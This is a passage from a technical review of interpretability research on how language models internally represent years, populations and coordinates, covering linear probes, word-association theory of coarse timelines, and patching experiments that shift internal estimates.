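Barenholtz applied this kind of vector to Gurnee and Tegmark's historical figures and places. He represented each name by averaging the static vectors for its words, such as "Karl" and "Popper". With the same people set aside for testing, three standard sets of vectors reached an R² of 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death and 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates. In his own retest, Llama 2 7B reached 0.78 for year of death and 0.87 for coordinates.

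The average of the vectors for "Karl" and "Popper" contains nothing specific to the philosopher. Barenholtz therefore also used Wikipedia2Vec, which has a vector for each Wikipedia article. It computes each vector from the words around links to the article and from the articles it is linked with. It has vectors for 63 percent of the historical figures, and the table compares the methods on held-out people from that group.

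| Source of the prediction | R² | Median error (years) | Correlation within centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of word vectors (GloVe) | 0.54 | 175 | 0.04 |
| Average of word vectors (Wikipedia2Vec) | 0.65 | 150 | 0.07 |
| Vector for the identified person | 0.80 | 109 | 0.14 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.74 | 124 | 0.10 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.82 | 84 | 0.12 |

The vectors for identified people did better than Pythia and about as well as Llama 2 7B. The vectors for places matched Pythia but did clearly worse than Llama 2, with a median error of about 2,450 kilometres compared with Llama 2's 760.

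This comparison favours the vectors in one respect, because each vector is already tied to a specific person, whereas a language model is given only a name. That may be why Llama 2 has the smaller median error but almost the same R². Its errors could be smaller for most people but occasionally very large when a name is ambiguous.

Barenholtz also found that the vectors and the model contain largely the same information. When he removed from Llama 2's hidden states everything that the averaged word vectors could predict, R² for year of death fell from 0.78 to about 0.3. Removing a random part of the same size made almost no difference.

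He argues that a successful probe cannot show that language models have a timeline, since fixed word associations give much the same result, but he does not conclude that models lack one. Word associations matter for near misses because they largely reflect what groups have in common, such as the institutions, events and vocabulary that people of one period share.

The model does outperform the vectors in one test. Barenholtz divided the historical figures into five periods with equal numbers of people and predicted the dates in each period using probes fitted to the other four. Over all the predictions, Llama 2 7B scored an R² of 0.19, while the vectors for identified people scored −0.27, worse than always predicting the average. In the three middle periods, where the probe had been fitted to both earlier and later dates, Llama 2's median error was 97 to 133 years, close to the 101 years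 it achieved when no period was left out. It did badly on the earliest and latest periods, which lay outside the range of dates used to fit the probe.

Gurnee and Tegmark left out one century at a time and found that the errors hardly grew. A one-century gap in the data should make little difference to a probe that is typically off by about two centuries. Barenholtz's wider gaps are a harder test, and Llama 2 still does better on them than static vectors, so its hidden states seem to contain some chronological ordering that the vectors lack.

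### Ordering people within a century

Barenholtz found only a weak correlation between predicted and true years of death among people who died in the same century. Over all the historical figures, whose years of death span nearly 2,800 years, the within-century correlation was 0.12 for Llama 2 7B, 0.10 for Pythia and 0.05 for GloVe. Within decades it was close to zero. He concludes that the models' advantage lies mostly in putting people in the right century, not in ordering them within it.

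However, the size of the errors alone would produce correlations this low. Years of death within a century have a standard deviation of only about 29 years, and the typical error of the probe for Llama 2 7B is seven times as large. If the probe tracked differences between people equally well within centuries and across them, with the same amount of scatter everywhere, the correlation within centuries would be about 0.12. The same calculation gives 0.10 for Pythia and 0.06 for GloVe. These figures match the measured values almost exactly, so the low correlations do not show that the hidden states contain the century and nothing finer. The probe does not reliably find the right century either, since half of its predictions are off by more than 95 years.

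A probe fitted to a single century does much better. The ridge probe of Emneby and colleagues had an R² of 0.72 on people born between 1900 and 1999, so its predictions must have had a correlation of at least 0.85 with the true birth years. If those birth years were spread evenly over the century, its typical error was about 15 years. Part of the improvement may come from the training text, which probably contains more about people born in the twentieth century than about medieval people. It may also help that the probe doesn't have to use one set of weights for three thousand years.

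This probe, too, may be relying on the groups people belong to. Silent-film actors, for example, were mostly born before television presenters, and Emneby and colleagues did not test static vectors on the same people. But the probe shows that the hidden states of Llama 2 7B contain enough information to order people by birth date within a century, whatever the source of that information.

A formula that predicts only the year could also miss information about time that has some other shape. Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, looked for such information in Llama 2 7B, using 29,503 songs, films and books from Gurnee and Tegmark's data. His method searches for the curves over time that a linear formula can read best. The best one was almost exactly the year itself, which supports earlier studies' choice to predict the year.

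Other curves carried more information. When Modell rearranged the best five so that each was concentrated on a short stretch of time, they roughly separated the decades from the 1950s to the 2010s, with R² scores between 0.34 and 0.44. The method could pick out curves that change from one year to the next, but the curves it read best were much broader. A straight-line probe therefore misses some information about a work's decade, but Modell's results give no sign of a hidden scale that is accurate to the year.

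### Rough readings and exact answers

These errors are a problem for the idea that answers come from a coarse internal estimate, because models often give the exact year. Wallat and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B did so for about half of the historical events they tested. In *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, Ellinger and Groh (2026) asked newer models for the birth and death dates of people on a Wikipedia list of essential biographies. When they ignored the day and month, Ministral 3 3B was right 75 percent of the time, Qwen3.5-9B 84 percent and Gemma 4 31B 83 percent. The scoring also accepted correct answers vaguer than a year, so the share of exact years may be slightly lower.

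Even the best birth-year estimate that probes read is too imprecise to regularly produce 1904 for Popper, let alone the correct 1902. If a model took its answers from an estimate with a typical error of 15 years, and the errors followed a bell curve, it would give the exact year about 3 percent of the time and come within two years about 13 percent of the time. Half of its answers would be off by more than ten years. Someone who knew only that Popper was a twentieth-century philosopher from Vienna would do about as well.

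The comparison is loose because the probe results and the answers come from different models and concern different people. The most obvious difference is in how famous the people are. Ellinger and Groh started from a list of 1,929 people, whereas Gurnee and Tegmark used 37,539, many of whom must be obscure. Models may have much more precise information about the famous ones.

Barenholtz's results give this reply limited support. For Llama 2 7B, R² was 0.82 for people with a Wikipedia2Vec vector and 0.68 for those without one, who are presumably less well known. But the second group's years of death are less spread out, with a standard deviation of 396 years instead of 482, which lowers R² even if the errors are the same size. The typical errors are about 204 and 224 years, a difference of about a tenth. However, having a vector is a weak sign of fame, since almost two thirds of the people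 have one. A better test would look at the few hundred most famous people separately.

The errors may also be large because the probes were applied to bare names. The model had not been asked for a date, so it may not yet have retrieved one. Gurnee and Tegmark tested this by putting a question before the name, such as one asking for a book's release date, and found little or no improvement. Putting ten random tokens before the name made the readings noticeably worse.

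These probes read the hidden state at the name, but in the usual outline of recall, the model picks out the answer later, at the end of the prompt. The position can matter, since the probe for headlines did notably better when it read the hidden state at a full stop added after the headline. Heinzerling and Inui's probes for birth year, which use a related method called partial least squares, do not show how close the hidden state comes to the true date, because they predict the model's own answers.

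In a different task, a probe can be about as accurate as the model's own answers. *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* (2026) had a language model continue series of numbers, and fitted a probe to predict the average of the model's answers from its hidden states. The probe's mean squared error against the true next value was 0.0562, compared with 0.0555 for the average of the model's answers. However, the prompt contained the earlier numbers, so the model did not have to recall anything.

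A probe's error is only an upper limit on how imprecise the information in the hidden state is. A better method might read the same state more accurately, and the model can combine information from several layers and positions. The model may also store a year in a form that does not resemble a scale, for instance as an association between a name and the tokens "190" and "2".

Testing on held-out names makes this kind of storage especially hard to detect. A probe can predict the year for a new person only if the hidden states express years in a way common to many people. If each person's exact year depended on a separate association, the probe would miss that year, however well the model could use it. Gurnee and Tegmark's neural networks would miss it too, so the fact that they did no better than the linear probes does not rule out this kind of storage.

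If a model stores exact years separately from the rough scale that a probe reads, it can answer exactly even though the probe's readings are imprecise. But such a model doesn't need the rough scale to answer, which makes it harder to argue that near misses come from coarse estimates. For the scale to explain near misses, the model would have to use it when exact recall fails, and the resulting errors would then usually be ten years or more, not two.

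## Why a scale learned from text would be coarse

Text tends to mention neighbouring years together. An article about 1914 is more likely to mention 1916 than 1816. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically how this pattern can produce a scale of years in simple models of words. Adjacent years differ only slightly on that scale compared with the large differences between eras, which could explain why probes read dates only roughly.

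### From neighbouring words to waves

The theory starts from how often two words occur near each other. Karkada and colleagues counted this in English Wikipedia for the 25,000 most common words, which include the years. They counted pairs up to 16 words apart and gave closer pairs more weight. They then compared how often words i and j occur together, P_ij, with how often they would do so by chance, P_i P_j:

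association = (P_ij − P_i P_j) ÷ ½(P_ij + P_i P_j)

The result is 0 for words that meet only by chance, and it lies between −2 and 2.

The central assumption is that the association between two years depends only on the interval between them, so that 1810 and 1820 are as closely associated as 1910 and 1920. In Wikipedia this is roughly true. Apart from a constant, the association falls off exponentially as the interval grows:

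association = exp(−interval ÷ σ)

A larger σ means a slower fall. The years of the two world wars fit less well, because so many articles discuss those wars.

Static word vectors condense the full table of associations. Training them with word2vec, the standard method, is roughly equivalent to choosing vectors whose products reproduce the table. Each vector has a limited number of entries, so training keeps only the strongest patterns in the table.

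For words on an evenly spaced scale, those patterns are waves. To see why, take a wave along the timeline and replace its value at each year with a weighted average over the surrounding years. A slow wave survives this almost intact, because neighbouring years have similar values. A fast wave nearly vanishes, because its highs and lows cancel. Multiplying by the table of associations performs this kind of averaging, so slow waves are strong patterns in the table and fast waves are weak ones. With an exponential fall-off, each wave contributes one component to the vectors, and the variance of that component (its squared amplitude) is

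variance = 2σ ÷ (1 + σ²k²)

where k is the speed of the wave. The theory rescales the timeline to run from −1 to 1. For the years 1700 to 2020, one unit is therefore 160 years, and both σ and k use that unit.

### An example with σ = 1

With σ = 1, the association between two years falls to 37 percent of its starting value when they are 160 years apart. Years do not repeat in a cycle as months do, so the scale has two open ends, and only certain waves fit it. The odd-numbered components are sine waves for which tan k = −σk. The even-numbered components are cosine waves, shifted to average zero, for which tan k = k ÷ (1 + σ(1 + σ)k²). Solving these equations gives the following values.

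| Component | k | Length of one full wave (years) | Variance | Share of all variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.03 | 495 | 0.391 | 45% |
| 2 | 3.29 | 306 | 0.170 | 20% |
| 3 | 4.91 | 205 | 0.080 | 9% |
| 5 | 7.98 | 126 | 0.031 | 4% |
| 9 | 14.21 | 71 | 0.010 | 1% |

Component 1 rises through most of the period, so it distinguishes the eighteenth century from the twentieth. It has about 40 times the variance of component 9, which rises and falls once every 71 years, still far too slowly to separate 1902 from 1904. A wave that repeated every four years would have roughly a ten-thousandth of the variance of component 1. The vectors for adjacent years are therefore almost identical, and the squared distance between them is about a hundredth of that between vectors for years 160 years apart.

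The size of the contrast depends on σ. If associations faded over 40 years instead of 160, component 1 would have only about ten times the variance of component 9. The slow waves would still be the strongest, as they are for any exponential fall-off.

### How finely a linear probe could read the scale

Karkada and colleagues also ask how well a linear formula can recover the year from the strongest r components. They prove that, for the best formula,

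squared error ÷ variance of the years ≤ (12/π²) × L²/(L² − 1) × 1/(r − 1)

where L is the number of points on the scale. The left-hand side is the same as 1 − R². The 321 years from 1700 to 2020 have a standard deviation of 92.7 years, so the limit on the typical error is about 102 ÷ √(r − 1) years. Five components give a limit of 51 years, and bringing it down to ten years takes more than a hundred. Because the squared error falls only as 1/r, halving the error requires about four times as many components.

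This bound is an upper limit, and the proof covers only a scale that wraps around, like the months. On such a scale the actual error is almost as large as the limit, because the value to be predicted jumps from 2020 back to 1700 and smooth waves reproduce a jump badly. A timeline with open ends has no jump, and applying the same least-squares calculation to the open-ended waves with σ = 1 gives much smaller errors.

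| Components used | Upper limit on a circular scale (years) | Error on an open scale, σ = 1 (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 51 | 4.9 |
| 9 | 36 | 2.3 |
| 21 | 23 | 0.7 |

A shortage of components is therefore not enough to make a timeline coarse. But the figures in the last column assume that the vectors contain only the waves. Real vectors also encode everything else about a word, which acts as noise for a probe that estimates the year. If every component also carried unrelated variation with the same variance as component 9, only a fortieth of component 1's, the typical error of the best linear formula would rise to about 16 years, however many components it used.

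Under this theory, fine distinctions are possible but fragile, because limited space and noise remove the fast waves first and leave the slow ones.

Karkada and colleagues tested the bound using word vectors for the years 1900 to 2020. They fitted probes to 60 randomly chosen years, tested them on another 60, and repeated this 100 times for each number of components. They report that the error on the fitted years fell at the predicted rate. The error could have fallen faster on an ideal open timeline, which suggests that irregularities in real vectors matter.

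### From word vectors to language models

The proofs concern word vectors, which depend only on which words occur together. Language models also use word order and context, and no proof shows that their hidden states must follow the same rule.

The evidence that they do comes from Karkada and colleagues, who gave Gemma 2 2B, a small open language model, phrases such as "In the year 1776" and took its hidden states at the last token. The states for successive years traced a curve much like the one the theory predicts. Years with the same final digits, such as 1735 and 1835, also had similar states, because Gemma processes years digit by digit. The theory does not predict this pattern. Gemma was the only language model they tested on years.

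*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) finds that the average effect of attention across a large body of text correlates strongly with how often words occur together, which may explain the resemblance. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the mathematics to other kinds of symmetry, with the circular scale as a special case, but does not show that the mathematics of word vectors applies to language models.

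Changing the training text is a more direct test. In *Convergent Evolution* (2026), Fu, Zhou and colleagues trained language models with 300 million parameters on 10 billion tokens. In one version of the text, they replaced every number with another drawn at random according to how common each number is, so that numbers were no longer related to the text around them. A linear probe could usually recover a number's remainder after division by 10 from the normally trained model, but did no better than chance on the model trained with replaced numbers. This shows that the text around numbers can determine what a linear probe finds in a language model. However, the remainder is the number's last digit, so the experiment does not show whether a representation of size or date would disappear too.

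Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) reach similar curves from a different starting point in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*. In their theory, the similarity between two hidden states can reflect how far apart the corresponding values are along a curve. They found support for the theory's main assumptions in language models. Their theory and Karkada and colleagues' account can both explain a curved scale, so finding one is only weak evidence that an exponential fall-off in associations causes it.

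### Compressed spacing and errors in populations

Years are nearly evenly spaced in the theory. For numbers that range from single digits to millions, several studies find spacing closer to logarithmic. On a logarithmic scale, equal ratios take up equal distances, so the step from 10 to 100 is as long as the step from 100,000 to 1,000,000.

AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025), in *Number Representations in LLMs*, tested this with numbers close to powers of ten. Their prompts made the model repeat a number, and they recorded the hidden state just before it did so. They reduced the states to a single line in two ways. One used the direction along which the states varied most, ignoring the numbers' values. The other, partial least squares, fitted the direction to those values. They measured how much the gaps between successive powers of ten grew. On their index, 1 means logarithmic spacing,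 10 means linear spacing, and anything below 1 means spacing more compressed than logarithmic.

| Model | Direction of greatest variation | Direction fitted to the values |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.58 | 1.15 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.54 | 4.65 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.83 | 2.62 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.05 | 14.87 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.33 | 1.93 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.14 | 2.00 |

The index differs between models, and some of its values are unreliable. In Llama 3.1 8B, the numbers were barely in order along the direction of greatest variation, and the fitted value for Mistral varied widely between runs. But in every model, the fitted direction made the spacing look less compressed. A probe trained to predict numbers can stretch the scale, so its success is weak evidence of the original spacing.

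Part of the compression may come from the length of the numerals. Each tenfold increase adds a digit, so a model that represented only the number of digits would appear to have a logarithmic scale. AlQuabeh and colleagues ran the same test on strings of random letters of matching lengths. In most models the strings were less well ordered than the numbers, but in Pythia they gave almost the same result as the numbers, with an index of 0.53.

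Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, separated the effect of a number's size from that of its digit count. He placed 26 numbers between 1 and 1,000 in simple sentences and compared the distances between their hidden states with logarithmic and even spacing. In the upper half of Llama 3 8B's layers, the distances correlated at 0.93 to 0.96 with logarithmic spacing and at 0.51 to 0.69 with even spacing. Logarithmic spacing also fitted better in Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Size on a logarithmic scale accounted for 55 to 63 percent of the variation in the distances, and digit count for 8 to 15 percent. Štefánik and colleagues instead think that models represent numbers mainly with wave-like codes, but Cacioli's test of overall distances could easily miss fine periodic structure.

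Cacioli argues that small numbers are much more common in text, so a model with limited capacity does best to represent them more finely than large ones. In a sample of 500,000 web documents, he found that the frequency of whole numbers fell with their size roughly as this explanation requires. He did not train models on text with a different mix of numbers, so his evidence is correlational.

If the same spacing applied to recalled populations, errors would be proportional to size. Suppose the internal estimate is off by 0.1 on a scale of base-10 logarithms. That is a factor of 1.26 wherever it happens:

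| True population | Estimate if too low by 0.1 | Estimate if too high by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 794 | 1,259 |
| 173,026 (Akhisar) | 137,000 | 218,000 |
| 10,000,000 | 7,940,000 | 12,590,000 |

This prediction also requires the noise to be equally large all along the scale. In *Same Geometry, Opposite Noise*, Cacioli (2026) measured how much the hidden state for a number varied from one sentence to another, and found that the variation shrank as the numbers grew. If estimates behaved the same way, a number 100 times larger would have an error roughly 40 times larger, so errors would still grow with size, but less than proportionally. Cacioli tested numbers only up to 1,000, well below the population of most towns.

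Proportional errors in answers would be weak evidence for a compressed scale, because outdated census figures and rounding in print also produce errors that grow with a town's size.

### Why linear probes still work

Linear probes can succeed even if a model's scale is logarithmic, for several reasons. The simplest is that researchers can fit the probe to the logarithm of the number rather than the number itself, as Yuchi and colleagues did. Their probe recovered sizes well overall, but its estimates could not show which of two numbers was larger when they differed by less than about 15 percent.

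A probe for twentieth-century dates also could not distinguish a logarithmic scale from an even one, because a short stretch of a curve is almost straight. Between 1900 and 2000, a scale based on the logarithm of the year departs from an even one by less than a year. Between populations of 1,000 and 1,000,000, the two scales differ greatly.

Hidden states also have thousands of entries, so the scale can bend through many directions. A probe can combine several of the resulting waves in a weighted sum that is nearly a straight line, as in the calculation for the open timeline. A probe trained on few examples can fit almost anything. Cacioli's probe fitted his 26 numbers perfectly at every layer, which he recognised as overfitting.

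There is evidence that models compress dates differently, according to distance from the present. *The Other Mind* tested 12 models by having them rate the similarity of pairs of years between 1525 and 2524. In most models, the ratings best fitted a scale that was logarithmic in the distance from 2025. On such a scale, an internal error equivalent to 5 years for someone born in 1975 would be equivalent to about 52 years for someone born in 1500. This does not fit well with the rule that only the interval matters, under which 1530 and 1540 should be as distinct as 1930 and 1940. Both could be roughly right if the rule holds over a few recent centuries but not for earlier dates.

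### From years to people

All these results concern words for years and numerals. A person's name is neither, so a scale for names needs separate support.

Karkada and colleagues' theory suggests one way a model could learn such a scale from text. They deleted every association between two months from a table of word associations in Wikipedia, and word vectors trained on the rest still placed the months in a circle in the right order. The information came from other words, such as "ski", which occurs more often with December than with August. In the theory, any word can have a point in time around which it occurs most often. A philosopher's name could get a position on the timeline in the same way, from the institutions, events and colleagues mentioned alongside it, though Karkada and colleagues did not test names.

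Popper's name appears in text alongside the years of his books and lectures as well as 1902, the year he was born, so the years associated with it would centre on a later date. To estimate a birth year from that centre, a probe would have to subtract a typical age. Because people become known at very different ages, this would add error even if the scale of years were perfect.

Word associations also fail to explain much of what probes find in language models. Barenholtz averaged the initial vectors that Llama 2 7B and Pythia 2.8B have for the tokens in a name, before any layer has processed them. Probes on these averages predicted year of death with an R² of only 0.52 to 0.60, about the same as probes on averaged static vectors. Probes on Llama's later layers reached 0.78. Most of that improvement must come from processing the name as a whole, which the theory does not cover.

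AlQuabeh and colleagues tested named people and places by asking two Llama models for the birth years of celebrities and the populations of cities and countries. They kept only the correct answers and fitted probes to the hidden states at the question mark. The rank correlation between the probe readings and the true values was 0.84 for birth years and 0.63 for populations in Llama 3.1 8B, and 0.03 and 0.62 in Llama 3.2 1B. These figures show some order in the larger model but do not establish compressed spacing. Fitted probes of this kind hide compression, and the groups they compared no longer rose by factors of ten, so an index of 1 no longer meant a logarithmic scale.

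Karkada and colleagues prove that, in a large enough vocabulary, changing a fixed number of associations leaves the strongest components almost unchanged, which is why the circle remained after the deletion in the months experiment. By the same reasoning, one strong association between "Popper" and "1902" should barely move his name on the timeline. This fits the possibility that models store exact years separately from the rough scale.

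## Whether moving the internal estimate moves the answer

If a model stores exact years separately from a rough timeline, it may never use the timeline to answer. Researchers can test this by patching, which here means shifting the hidden state in the direction a probe associates with later years and checking whether the model then gives a later year. When Heinzerling and Inui did this to Llama 2, the answers usually moved in the right direction, but often by much more than a near miss.

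### A probe for the coming answer

Heinzerling and Inui chose six numeric attributes from the public database Wikidata: birth year, year of death, population, elevation, latitude and longitude. For each, they sampled 1,000 well-known people or places from the top tenth by Wikipedia article length and number of Wikidata links. They asked the model questions such as "How high is Sondrio?" and recorded its answers. They also saved the model's hidden state at the last token of the name, about 30 percent of the way through its layers.

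Llama 2 13B has 5,120 entries in each hidden state, so an ordinary regression on 1,000 examples would fit them perfectly by accident. Heinzerling and Inui instead used partial least squares, which looks for a few directions along which the hidden states and the answers vary together. Let H be a table with one hidden state per row and y the list of answers, both measured from their averages. The first direction is

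w₁ = Hᵀy ÷ ‖Hᵀy‖

where the division gives it a length of 1. The position of each hidden state along this direction is its score, t₁ = Hw₁. The method then removes from H everything that t₁ can predict and searches the remainder for the next direction. After k rounds, the internal estimate is a weighted sum of the scores:

estimate = average answer + c₁t₁ + c₂t₂ + … + c_k t_k

In Llama 2 13B, seven directions predicted birth year with an R² of 0.91. The R² was only 0.43 for elevation and at least 0.79 for the other four attributes. When Heinzerling and Inui shuffled the answers or replaced the hidden states with random numbers, the method found nothing predictive.

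These scores measure how well a probe predicts the model's answers rather than the true values. Most answers about famous people are presumably correct, so a probe fitted to the true values would look much the same. The two kinds of probe differ only where the model is wrong, and R² doesn't separate those cases from the rest. The birth years in Heinzerling and Inui's plot also range from −3760 to 2468, and a few extreme values can dominate the score.

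### Plateaus and jumps

To test whether these directions affect the answer, Heinzerling and Inui shifted the model's hidden states for 100 new people or places per attribute, along one direction at a time. They used 80 steps, which covered the range of values in the fitting data. They made each change at five neighbouring layers and at up to four tokens around the end of the name, because later layers can partly undo a change made in one place.

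The rank correlation between the size of the push and the answer is 1 if a larger push always gives a larger answer. For Llama 2 13B, it averaged 0.88 for elevation, 0.84 for birth year, 0.82 for year of death, 0.76 for latitude, 0.65 for population and 0.55 for longitude.

Elevation was the hardest attribute to predict but the easiest to push. A good prediction requires the hidden state to distinguish Sondrio, at 360 metres, from higher and lower towns, whereas a push can produce a high rank correlation just by making the answers larger. Longitude was easier to predict than to push, perhaps partly because it jumps from 180 to −180 degrees in the Pacific.

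The effect is uneven in the individual answers. In the table, a push of 1 is the largest towards higher values, and a push of 0 leaves the model unchanged. Heinzerling and Inui tried six directions for Popper's birth year, and the table includes two of them.

| Push | Popper's birth year, first direction | Popper's birth year, fifth direction | Population of Zittau |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1941 | 2012 | 7.5 billion |
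| 0.7 | 1941 | 1968 | 7.5 billion |
| 0.4 | 1932 | 1957 | 1.3 billion |
| 0.3 | 1929 | 1929 | 1.3 billion |
| 0.2 | 1902 | 1929 | 1.3 billion |
| 0.1 | 1902 | 1902 | 10 million |
| 0 | 1902 | 1902 | 40,000 |
| −0.1 | 1887 | 1882 | 40,000 |
| −0.2 | 1882 | 1882 | 25,000 |
| −1.0 | 1815 | 1880 | 12,000 |

Rank correlation measures only order, so Zittau's answers have a correlation of 0.98 with the push even though the first step upwards multiplies the stated population by 250. Popper's first direction scores 0.91, although some medium-sized pushes towards earlier years gave 1619 and a larger one gave 1888.

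Heinzerling and Inui suggest that the jumps come partly from how the model splits numbers into tokens and partly from numerals that are frequent in its training text. The model's answers about Popper also repeat certain years, with 1929 appearing along three of the six directions and 1955 along two.

As the push grew, the answer stayed at 1902 and then jumped. If the model simply read its answer from a scale, a small push should give a small error, such as 1903 or 1905. Along five of the six directions, the closest wrong year in the published table is 1888, which is 14 years off. The table lists only about a quarter of the steps, so closer years may have appeared at others. The sixth direction, which had the weakest effect, produced two near misses, 1901 and 1906. Both came from pushes towards earlier years, so the change to 1906 went the wrong way.

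A rough scale and an exact association could together produce such a plateau. Suppose the model's probabilities for different years follow a bell curve centred on its internal estimate, with a standard deviation of 15 years, and a stored association makes 1902 seven times as likely as it would otherwise be. The answer will then stay at 1902 until the estimate has moved about 30 years later, and then jump straight to around 1932.

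Under these assumptions, the scale would rarely affect a well-learned date, but it would largely determine the answer for someone whose birth year the model had barely learned. Heinzerling and Inui tested only well-known people and places, so their results are little evidence about obscure ones, where a coarse estimate is most likely to matter.

### Directions that move other attributes

Pushing along a direction for one attribute also changes answers about others. Heinzerling and Inui measured this for nine attributes, including area, founding date and the year a person started working. In Llama 2 7B, the average rank correlation was 0.65 for the attribute they meant to change and 0.53 for the rest. They report 0.85 and 0.58 for the 13B model, but the nine intended effects in their figure average only about 0.74, so the larger model's advantage in specificity is smaller than reported.

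The table shows the intended effect and the largest side effect for the six original attributes in the 13B model.

| Direction for | Effect on that attribute | Largest side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Birth year | 0.84 | Start of work, 0.84 |
| Year of death | 0.82 | Birth year, 0.68 |
| Elevation | 0.88 | Birth year, 0.62 |
| Latitude | 0.76 | Year of death, 0.61 |
| Population | 0.65 | Birth year, 0.76 |
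| Longitude | 0.55 | Area, 0.71 |

Some of this overlap makes sense. People born later also start working later, so if a model uses its estimate of one date to work out the other, shifting that estimate should change both answers. But a person has no population for the model to estimate, and the direction for population still moved birth years more consistently than it moved populations.

Heinzerling and Inui tentatively suggest that the 7B model has a general scale from small to large, which it converts into years, metres or inhabitants depending on the context, and that the 13B model combines such a scale with more specific directions. If so, some of these pushes make the model give larger numbers in general, without changing what it represents about Popper's date of birth. They are weaker evidence for a coarse internal estimate than the birth-year results alone suggest.

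### Swapping values between people

A large push may also create a hidden state that never occurs in normal use and that affects the answer in ways the model does not ordinarily rely on. Emneby and colleagues reduced this risk by copying values between hidden states produced by prompts about real people. They gave Llama 2 7B prompts consisting of a name and "was born in 19", so the next digit gave the decade. They then replaced the hidden state's position along a chosen direction with the position from another person's prompt and left the rest of the hidden state alone. If the model took the decade from that direction, its answer should have moved to the other person's decade.

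The result depended on how the probe was fitted. The direction from a probe fitted without a penalty on large weights had no effect on the answer, although that probe predicted birth years reasonably well for people it wasn't fitted on. A search through combinations of the 100 directions it weighted most heavily also found none that moved the answer. A probe can therefore read a birth year from parts of the hidden state that the model doesn't use to answer.

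The best direction from a probe with a penalty cut the squared error from 13.7 to 7.1 squared decades. Taking square roots gives typical errors of 37 and 27 years, so the swap moved the answers only part of the way. Emneby and colleagues also searched for the single direction that moved the answers best, regardless of how well it predicted birth years, but it reduced the typical error only to about 25 years.

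Some of the remaining error may arise because Emneby and colleagues compared the answer with the second person's true decade, which the model might have got wrong anyway. They also changed only one direction at one layer, so the model could still draw on other parts of the hidden state. But their results give no sign that a single scale controls the date, even to within a decade or two.

Modell tried to steer Llama 2 7B towards particular years, using a curve through three directions instead of a straight line. He took 1,400 songs, films and books, 200 from each decade, and at each layer added the vector for each year from about 1950 to 2019. He measured success by the extent to which the model gave a year within two years of the target. Steering worked best at layer 8 or 14, depending on the work's decade, and had no effect from about layer 20 onwards. Success also varied greatly with the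 target year, and steering towards the 1950s often stopped the model from giving a year at all.

Modell's success measure is closer than the others to the size of a near miss, but his pushes were very strong. He made each vector 100 times as large as the part of the hidden state that his method attributes to the release date. The experiment therefore shows that these directions can control the year, but it doesn't show that the much smaller differences between ordinary hidden states also control it.

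There is similar evidence for places. In *More than Correlation*, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) changed spatial information inside two older models, DeBERTa and GPT-Neo, and found that this affected both the models' word predictions and their performance on a task that required geography.

### Comparing two people

A rough timeline might be more useful for deciding which of two people was born first, because that doesn't require an exact year. In *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning*, El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues tested this with Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. They kept only the people and places whose values the model could state correctly, then made 5,000 questions about pairs of them.

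Even with this selection, Llama correctly answered only about 75 percent of the questions about births and deaths, and 56 percent of those about latitude, where guessing would get 50 percent. The model evidently could not always use values it could state when asked directly.

The researchers fitted a partial least squares probe with five directions to the hidden states at the names, using only comparisons the model got right. R² was above 0.8 for all three attributes. They then pushed the second name's hidden state along the first direction and counted how often the answer switched between yes and no.

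Pushing the internal estimate changed Llama's answers about birth and death years much more often than pushing in a random direction. The results for birth years were similar in Mistral and Qwen. For latitude, the push did little better than a random one, which is unsurprising because the model was almost guessing. In Llama, pushes worked only in roughly the first half of the layers, which suggests that by that point the model had already passed the information from the name to other parts of the text.

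These results show that the direction affects comparisons as well as stated dates. However, the count includes every changed answer, whichever way it changed. A push that makes the second person seem younger should make the model answer more often that the first was born earlier, but the count cannot show whether this happened. El-Shangiti and colleagues also did not analyse the model's mistakes, so the study does not show whether wrong comparisons come from placing people wrongly on the timeline.

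Heinzerling and Inui left open whether a model correctly says which of Einstein and Popper was born first when its hidden states for the two are in the right order, and fails when they are not. Yuchi and colleagues found that, among models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, those whose early layers represented numerals in the prompt more accurately also compared them better. But a difference between models does not show what happens when one model gets a particular question wrong.

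### Overlapping attributes and irrelevant numbers

Researchers can also shift the internal estimate by changing the prompt instead of editing the hidden state directly. Takagi, Minegishi and colleagues (2025) did this in *Interpreting Multi-Attribute Confounding through Numerical Attributes in Large Language Models*, after examining how much the directions for different attributes overlap. They used Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 32 billion.

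Researchers fitted partial least squares probes to true values and tested them on 402 people with a known birth year, death year and start of work, and on 777 places with five known attributes. They then applied the probe for one attribute to questions about another. In Llama 3.1 8B, the probe for the start of work predicted birth years better than the birth-year probe did.

Part of this is unavoidable, because birth year and start of work have a rank correlation of 0.98 in a larger sample from Wikidata. Takagi and colleagues therefore used partial correlation, which measures how closely two quantities vary together when a third is held fixed. In Llama 3.1 8B, the birth-year probe's readings had a partial correlation above 0.3 with birth year, with the start of work held fixed. The start-of-work probe's readings had a lower partial correlation with the start of work, below 0.2. On birth-year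 questions, that probe's readings had a partial correlation above 0.4 with birth year, again with the start of work held fixed.

Population and area showed a similar imbalance. The population probe mostly read population, while the area probe read a mixture of the two. Takagi and colleagues think the better-known attribute dominates because models learn common facts more strongly. So an "internal estimate" of one attribute may be partly an estimate of another.

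In Llama 3.1 8B, the average correlation between a probe's reading and the true value also depended on the wording of the prompt. It was 0.74 when the prompt contained only a name and 0.82 when it asked for the attribute. Gurnee and Tegmark had found little benefit from adding a question, but they read the hidden state at the name.

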